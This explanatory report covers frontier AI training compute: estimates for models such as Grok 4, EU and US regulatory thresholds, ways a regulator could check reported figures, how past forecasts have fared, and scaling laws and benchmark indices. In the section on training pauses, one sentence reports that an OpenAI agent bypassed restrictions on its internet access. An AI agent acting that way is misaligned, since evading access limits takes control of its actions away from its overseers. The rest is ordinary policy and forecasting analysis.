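| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Hardware and company statements |

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to each database entry. There should be a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" entries and 31 for "speculative" entries. Even the narrowest range would put Grok 4's training compute anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

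Epoch's widest error range, for estimates it labels "speculative", is sometimes too wide. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that range would allow GPT-4's training compute to be only about twice that of GPT-3, its much weaker predecessor. The label is set by the least certain of three entries (compute, weights and training data), so the compute figure may well be more reliable than the label implies.

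As of September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the model with the largest known training run. Chips have become faster and more plentiful since then, so some developer has probably done a larger run that isn't publicly known. But newer models don't always use more training compute, as GPT-5 apparently used less than GPT-4.5.

Guesses circulate for the largest models of 2026. Forum participants have suggested about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5, for instance, assuming 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak. Those inputs are guesses about what a company of that size could devote to one run, so the result is closer in kind to the ceiling for Colossus 2 than to the estimate for Llama. It may be right to within a factor of three, but nobody outside the company can tell.

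### Why legislators chose a number of operations

A law about dangerous models has to say which models it covers, preferably before they exist. Training compute suits this purpose because developers have to allocate it before they start training. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the AI Act therefore expects developers to know in advance that they will cross its threshold.

The European Commission normally counts a model as a *general-purpose AI model* if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had suggested 10²². EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect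 the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no such risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission sent safety and security questions to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August 2026 and was reviewing the answers by October. Being sent questions doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

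The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is now low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at that rate 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $10 million. Colossus 2, as it was in June, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in under four hours.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it could neither confirm nor rule out. Only two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶. If the growth continues, Epoch AI expects about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

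The Commission must by law update the threshold when necessary. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, from an internal note, that the Commission made a threshold review one of its priorities for 2026. But in April it still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

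American rules have mostly used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than that. It also required reports on any linked group of machines in one data centre that could exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A 100 MW site full of GB200s would have twice that capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

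California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, revived the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, takes effect in January 2027.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that Congress had by early December, all of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

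Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objected that it would eventually catch much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs $10 million, so he is right that many start-ups could soon cross the threshold. But the framework behind the draft covers only companies that also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If the draft keeps that condition, it will exempt nearly all of those start-ups.

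### How a regulator could check a figure

EU law relies on developers to calculate their own totals. They can use either of the direct methods, provided that, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must also document their assumptions. The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

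An inspector with access to a developer's records could do both calculations and compare them. The model's files show how many weights it has and how many are active, and the training logs should show the number of tokens. Cloud invoices or the software that assigns chips to jobs show the chip-hours. If the two results differ by far more than 30 per cent, either an input is wrong or some of the work is missing from the logs.

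Forecasters can also check a computing estimate against electricity use. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied the 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts per chip, then by 2.03 to include other hardware, 1.2 for cooling and losses, and 0.75 because average draw is lower than peak draw. The result is about 310 gigawatt-hours. If the site's meters had recorded only 50 gigawatt-hours over the same months, xAI couldn't have done the training there with those chips. A high reading would be much weaker evidence that it had, because serving customers also uses electricity.

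Establishing that the records are complete is harder. A developer who wanted to stay below a threshold could leave out a phase of reinforcement learning, or label part of the training as an experiment. An inspector could restart training from one saved copy of the weights and check whether it produces the next. A match would show that the logged work was real, but it would not rule out unlogged work.

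Satellite pictures can't fill this gap, so someone has to see the developer's own records. The White House's "SI Force", which oversees advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors could also check the training totals if their contracts let them see the logs for every job run on the chips, not only the jobs the developer calls training.

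## What do forecasts of training compute say, and how have they fared?

Most forecasts of training compute begin with a chart. If a forecaster plots the largest language models since 2020 by release date, with training compute on a logarithmic scale (each step up the axis multiplies the figure by ten), they lie close to a straight line. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the slope as 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the 90 per cent confidence interval at 4 to 6 times. The simplest forecast extends the line:

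training compute after t years ≈ training compute now × 5^t

Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The trend line reaches about 5 × 10²⁷ in December 2026, seventeen months later. Growth of 4 times a year would give 3.6 × 10²⁷ by then, and growth of 6 times a year would give 6.3 × 10²⁷. Over so short a period, the exact growth rate matters less than the uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute. Over five years, the two rates would give results that differ by a factor of almost eight.

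The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting point. In 2018 OpenAI estimated that compute for the leading models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, according to the background notes to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site. That is growth of 11.5 times a year. Extending that rate from 2018 to 2025 gives a 27-million-fold increase, while growth of 5 times a year gives 78,000-fold. The rate varies a little even among recent record-setting models. From GPT-3, which Epoch AI puts at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, to Grok 4, compute grew 4.2 times a year. From Google's PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in April 2022, to Grok 4, it grew 5.1 times a year.

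### Money, chips and time

A developer can do more training by using more chips, using faster ones or running them for longer. Epoch AI measured each of these for the ten largest models at any time since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | just over a quarter |

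The three factors multiply to growth of 3.6 times a year, a little below the 4.2 times that Epoch measured directly over the same period. The figures differ because Epoch's data on each factor covered a different set of models.

Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives compute growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the observed 5. Longer training runs aren't a separate factor because developers pay for every hour a chip runs, so the cost already includes them.

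Better chips are the only source of growth in training compute that does not require more spending, so if budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow by only about 50% a year. Budgets were still growing in late 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, so the companies could have afforded to spend this much on training but spent less.

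### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Suppose two developers with equal budgets plan to release a model on the same day. One starts training two years before the release, the other 8.6 months before. The late starter has better chips and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year for the same money, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these gains make a month of training worth about four times as much if it starts a year later. The late starter begins 15.4 months after its rival, so each of its months is worth about six times as much. It trains for only 36 per cent as long but gets more than twice as much useful training.

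Waiting too long is also a mistake, because little time remains to train. For a run of L years that ends on a fixed date, the useful training is proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's interval for the optimum is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows precisely how fast methods improve. If only chips improved, the limit would be 40 months.

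Training runs have been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate they will reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If they then stop lengthening and nothing else changes, training compute will grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5.

The calculation assumes that a developer chooses the chips and methods on the first day and keeps them. Epoch notes that a developer can add new chips during a run. Developers can also use post-training to apply new methods to a model they have already trained, so training in several stages could last longer than nine months in total. The limit applies most strongly to a single uninterrupted run with one method.

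### Forecasts from supply and budgets

Extending a line says nothing about whether the chips and electricity will exist. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether growth of 4 times a year, its estimate at the time, could technically continue until 2030. It calculated the largest run that each possible obstacle would allow:

| Obstacle | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
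| Power across many sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last row reflects the need to finish each update to the weights before starting the next, however many chips the developer has.

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, though it did not predict that anyone would pay for one. It expected power to be the first constraint. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times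 Llama's, or roughly 6 GW. Starting from Grok 4, training compute only has to triple each year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

A more specific forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much computing a fictional leading company would have. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year and the leader's share of it 1.4 times a year, with about 40 per cent of its chips used for training until 2027. For the run between July 2025 and February 2026, the steps are:

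1. **Chips.** 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide × 9 per cent for the leader × 40 per cent for training ≈ 650,000.
2. **Speed.** 650,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (16-bit) × 30 per cent utilisation ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
3. **Total.** Eight months at that speed ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Dean used the same method to estimate 10²⁷ FLOP for a training run that ended in May 2025 and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for one ending in March 2027. He called his projection of chip supply informed, but his estimate of how the company's computing is divided "a best guess".

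### Counting models instead of measuring the largest

A regulator needs to know how many models will exceed a compute threshold, as well as how much compute the largest will use. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending on its hardware, the chips' performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute used by other models will be distributed below that maximum roughly as it has been in the past, samples a projected number of models from that distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

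Epoch's median projection was 10 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61, if spending on one training cluster levels off at $30 billion, to 528, if it reaches $1 trillion and many companies compete. For the median scenario, Epoch's researchers first assumed a $300 billion cluster in 2030, then cut this to $200 billion because all the projected training combined would have needed too much electricity.

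Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, also modelled how releases are distributed over training compute, and forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. They used the same Epoch database, so the two forecasts share its gaps. By mid-2025 Epoch had confirmed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, about 15 a year since GPT-4. At that pace there would be about 85 by the end of 2028, just short of the low end of the forecast. If the 22 models Epoch couldn't confirm also exceed the threshold, the same calculation gives about 140. The count could therefore reach the forecast range with little or no acceleration in releases.

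It is less clear whether anyone will be able to count that many models. The database covers only notable models, such as those that set a new standard or cost over $1 million. Epoch warns that the total number of models well below the frontier could easily be four times its projections. By 2028, 10²⁵ FLOP will be very far below the frontier.

### What crowds of forecasters expected

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, run by the American research institute RAND, asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before 1 June 2027. In December 2025 the consensus was 81 per cent for an American developer and 55 per cent for one elsewhere, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. (Both can come true, so the figures need not add up to 100.)

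Given the trend, 81 per cent looks low. The threshold is only twice the estimate for Grok 4, and the trend line crossed it that same month, with almost eighteen months left. Some of the doubt was probably about whether such a run would be disclosed. The 55 per cent is easier to defend. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. With that capacity, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over four months if Alibaba used the whole site for one run at 35 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

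Metaculus, a website where the public can enter forecasts, has a similar question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), with a separate forecast for each of several years. In mid-2025 the site displayed a figure of 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, very close to the figure for Grok 4. This is weak evidence of foresight, because Metaculus showed one headline figure for the whole group of forecasts without indicating which year it was for.

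Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) compares the training compute of the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries. The median answer from 23 forecasters was a difference of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is hard to believe. Even if growth slows to threefold a year, the largest training run will use around 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, so the two models would have to be within 0.05% of each other. The answer scale stopped at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no more than Grok 4 alone used, and most forecasters seem to have stayed within it.

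Forecasters did better on Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*. For the one year with a result, their median forecast was about $128 million and the answer was $178 million, which was within the middle half of their predictions.

### Who decides if developers publish nothing?

Forecasts of training compute can't be scored until someone determines the outcome. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses a direct statement from the developer if there is one, and Epoch's estimate otherwise. If Epoch has stopped estimating training compute altogether, RAND's staff will consult experts or other research organisations.

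These rules are more careful than most, but they leave several ways for the result to part from the truth:

- **A weak estimate counts in full.** RAND ignores Epoch's confidence labels. A "speculative" estimate can be wrong by a factor of 30, so an entry of 1.1 × 10²⁷ would settle the question as "yes" even though the true figure might be 4 × 10²⁵.
- **The estimate may never come.** If a developer releases a model without details, RAND will wait for Epoch. The rules set no limit to the wait, and the appeal to experts applies only if Epoch gives up estimating in general. Epoch AI already keeps a separate category for models whose compute it can't confirm.
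- **An old model can cancel the question.** RAND will void it if a model released before September 2025 turns out to have used 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's range for Grok 4 extends to 1.5 × 10²⁷, so one sentence from its developer could do this.

The second problem is the most likely, because the leading American companies have the largest budgets and disclose the least about training. A "no" in June 2027 might mean only that nobody outside those companies could estimate their models' training compute.

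A change in policy can also leave a forecast unscored. In February 2024 Metaculus asked, in *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), whether the government would find, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The 32 forecasters gave this a 90 per cent chance. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, almost certainly because President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI that day, and with it the duty to report such models. The following month xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch estimates used well over 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecasters were probably right about the technology, but their forecast was not scored because the office that would have confirmed it was no longer responsible for doing so.

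Question writers could avoid much of this by asking about something outsiders can observe, such as the power capacity of the largest site or a company's reported spending on compute. These figures would measure the resources for training and not the training itself, but questions about them could at least be settled.

### The score in December 2026

Dean's forecast is the best test because he published his inputs as well as his result, and the actual values for some of those inputs have since become public.

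| Forecast | Predicted | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dean: world stock of chips, end of March 2026 | 22 million H100-equivalents (interpolated) | about 20 million |
| Dean: leading company's compute costs, 2025 | $16 billion | about $17 billion (OpenAI) |
| Dean: the same, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
| Dean: largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ |
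| Trend of 5 times a year: largest run by December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch: models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 | 10 | at least 3 with an estimate |

The spending figures come from testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who put the 2026 total at triple that of 2025, as Epoch AI reports. Dean was very close on chips and on money in 2025, and somewhat low for 2026. (Another table in his forecast has lower costs, $12.5 billion and $30 billion, which fit less well.)

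The two rows on the largest run compare predictions about all training runs with a record of only the runs outsiders can estimate, so the predictions may not have failed, as they appear to have. Grok 4 was still the largest entry in September 2026, although the largest site had become more than three times as fast since Grok 4's release. Colossus 2, as it was in June, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 15 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Such a run would cost around $1 billion at the price per operation that Epoch estimates xAI paid for Grok 4. That is 2 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, and it would be surprising if nobody had done a run of this size. It is much harder to guess whether anyone has reached 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

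The trend line has the same gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth in training compute at 5 times a year and the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes less than six years, so the line seems to rest mainly on models released by 2025. It covers the period when outsiders could still estimate training compute, and would look the same if the growth rate had since halved or doubled.

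Undisclosed training runs can't explain a shortfall against Epoch's forecast of 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP in the same way, because the forecast covered only publicly announced models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. The three models in the table are a minimum, so the forecast may have been closer than it looks. If the full count is well below 10, developers may have done fewer large runs than forecast or published fewer details about them, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

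Some forecasts missed because of real developments rather than measurement errors. Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months because training budgets could not keep growing that fast. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. A forecaster who assumed that each flagship would need a larger training run than the last was therefore wrong about GPT-5. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat this drop. GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but OpenAI has not published its training compute, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

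### What a pause does to the line

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves a model's compute 6 per cent below the trend, and a three-month delay leaves it a third below. Neither shortfall would be visible on the chart, because Epoch's best estimates can be wrong by a factor of three. Pauses would change the growth rate only if they became routine. If a developer lost seven weeks every year, its training compute would grow fourfold a year instead of fivefold. Even this may overstate the effect, because builders keep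 installing chips during a pause and the next run can use them.

Pauses can distort estimates of training compute more than they affect the training itself. If a developer trains a model for 100 days but leaves the chips idle for two further weeks in the middle, an outsider who multiplies the number of chips by the days from start to finish will overestimate the total by 14 per cent. Cancelled releases lead to underestimates, because Epoch AI's database of published models leaves out models that developers never reveal or release, even though the computation took place. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned for October, according to Reuters, and by 17 November Epoch had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI built the successor from the shelved model's weights, the EU's rules count the earlier training towards its total, but an outsider who counted only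 the weeks since the pause would miss most of that total.

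## Does more computing power produce a more intelligent system?

Amodei's "country of geniuses" depends on scaling laws, which began as a narrower observation than the one he describes. Researchers trained hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that a short formula predicted how well each model would guess the next token. The formula gives an exact figure for how much those guesses improve with ten times the computation. Inferring greater intelligence from better guesses requires several more steps, and the evidence for them is mixed.

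### What ten times the computation buys

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the best-known version in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the *loss*, a measure of error. For each token of text, the program takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculates minus its natural logarithm. L is the average over all tokens, so lower is better.
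- N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the *irreducible loss*, the error that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens, because nobody can always predict the next word of a text.
- A and a determine how the error shrinks as the model grows. B and b do the same for the training data.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann's team then built a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records. Multiplying 6 × weights × tokens gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer with ten times as much computation could multiply both the weights and the tokens by √10, or about 3.16:

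| | Chinchilla | Ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Error from limited size, A/N^a | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Error from limited data, B/D^b | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Loss, L (from unrounded terms) | 1.937 | 1.865 |

Chinchilla would give the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 14.4 per cent, and the larger model about 15.5 per cent. A second tenfold increase in computing power would lower the loss by another 0.05, and a third by less than 0.04.

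These constants later turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated them again. They didn't have the raw results, so they read the size, compute and loss of about 240 models from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. Hoffmann's team had rounded its constants too much, and its software had stopped before reaching the best fit, as the team confirmed. With the corrected constants, the same tenfold increase lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, which is about a quarter less improvement than the original constants gave.

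The correction also resolved a contradiction about how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. A developer who makes the model 1 per cent larger has to use about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the loss by 1 per cent of a × A/N^a, and the reduction in data raises it by 1 per cent of b × B/D^b, so the best split is where those two products are equal. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that it should have been trained on more data, at about 70 tokens per weight instead of the 20 that Hoffmann's team used. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both, which agrees with the team's choice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows by differentiating the formula that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the budget, because a and b are also nearly equal.

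The law is less certain outside the range of the data. The reconstructed results stop at 16.2 billion weights and 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), and the larger model in the table is about 14 times beyond both limits. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that models kept learning in training runs that were extremely long for their size, but more slowly than scaling laws predict. Developers choose such runs because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on almost 39 tokens per weight.

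### From better guesses to abilities

The loss is an average over every token, so the last digit of a sum counts no more than a comma. A small change in the average can therefore hide a large change in one ability. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes the task in 13 per cent of attempts, and at 99 per cent this rises to 37 per cent. Someone who only counted finished tasks might think an ability had suddenly appeared, although accuracy per step had improved gradually.

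The irreducible loss isn't a limit on intelligence either. It exists partly because even a genius couldn't predict some text, such as the name a novelist will give the next character. A model that had reached this minimum might still be unable to plan a good experiment. Losses from different developers are also hard to compare, because they depend on the text and on how each developer's program splits it into tokens. The law's biggest limitation for present models is that it describes them before post-training, which can greatly change what they do well.

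### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, probably after trying to build a model good enough to call GPT-5. Many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found it worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic, which was "a big disaster" for OpenAI. GPT-5, released in August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

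Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computation for *pre-training*, the first pass over large text collections, as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Tripling post-training now improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training, at about a hundredth of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using the new methods could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old post-training.

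OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models make each post-training experiment slower and more expensive, good post-training data is slow to design and collect, and competition from rivals threatened its revenue. OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have occupied around half of them for three months.

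Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply compute by 56 over the same period. Some of the models with the most training compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly better than their competitors. Training compute has therefore been a poor guide to which company's released model is best.

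But GPT-5 doesn't show that OpenAI needed less computing power overall. The company's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of this paid for experiments, which aren't counted in the final model's training compute. Comparing GPT-5 with earlier models also isn't a controlled test of the effect of compute, because OpenAI had changed its methods, and GPT-5 might have been much better still with ten times the computation.

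The saving from post-training was also temporary. According to one estimate that Epoch cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it again would double the total compute. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the newsletter Latent Space calls it "the first Stargate" model, after OpenAI's new data centres. Both descriptions are consistent with a larger run, but neither includes a figure, and a company is unlikely to promote a new flagship model by saying that it used less compute.

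### Better methods and longer answers

*Algorithmic efficiency* means getting the same result from less computation through better methods. Estimates of how fast it grows differ greatly. Epoch assumed a threefold gain each year when it calculated the best length for a training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from models' benchmark scores and got results consistent with earlier work.

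One reason for the disagreement is that a discovery can save much more computation at one scale than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) analyses the switch to Chinchilla's balance of weights and data from an older rule, which put most additional computation into making the model larger. By the corrected constants, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, took 1.6 times as much computation as the best split would have needed for the same loss. If OpenAI had followed the old rule with 100 times the computation, it would have used nearly five times as much as necessary.

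The other main reason estimates differ is that they include different things. An estimate based only on pre-training loss leaves out the reasoning techniques. If their tenfold saving is combined with a year of ordinary threefold progress, the gain is a factor of 30. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies between benchmarks. If the saving on one benchmark were twentyfold, the combined gain would be 60. Estimates for a single year could therefore range from 3 to 60 without any arithmetic error. The high figures are a poor basis for forecasts because they depend on a sudden improvement that may not happen again the next year.

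A model can also give better answers if its operator uses more computation on each question. A reasoning model does this by writing out intermediate steps. Another method is to let the model try several times. If it solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. Repeated attempts help most where a correct answer is easy to recognise, as in programming with good tests, and much less with a business plan whose flaws will take a year to appear.

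Rankings can depend on how much effort a model is set to use. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort but ties with its competitors at the next setting down. But more time doesn't always make up for a weaker model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent in simulations at about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes.

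### What the yardsticks can bear

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has one underlying capability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. In an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50 per cent and one with a capability of 160 would score 88 per cent. An increase in capability from 166 to 176 would raise the score only from 96 to 99.5 per cent. Because a nearly perfect score shows very little about how far a model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, the index has to rely on harder benchmarks. The method does not use compute data, so it avoids the circularity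 of imputed compute figures.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Like IQ, the index has no true zero, so it can't show what Wang's factor of 1,000 would mean. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166. It scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch has since changed the statistical model behind the index to estimate uncertainty better, so small gaps in the September figures deserve little weight. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

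Comparing models with people is harder. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, a LessWrong post, points out that most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI but little better than guessing on specialist science questions. Many models do the opposite. A single number can't rank people above models on the puzzles and below them on the science, so the post scores four skills separately.

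METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This is easier to interpret than an index, but a 50 per cent success rate is far below what most employers would accept. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about three and a half hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

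The newest models probably exceed that ceiling. When Epoch AI introduced its index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would mean about three doublings, to a time horizon of around 30 hours. This figure is extrapolated from the index, and METR would need longer tasks to check it.

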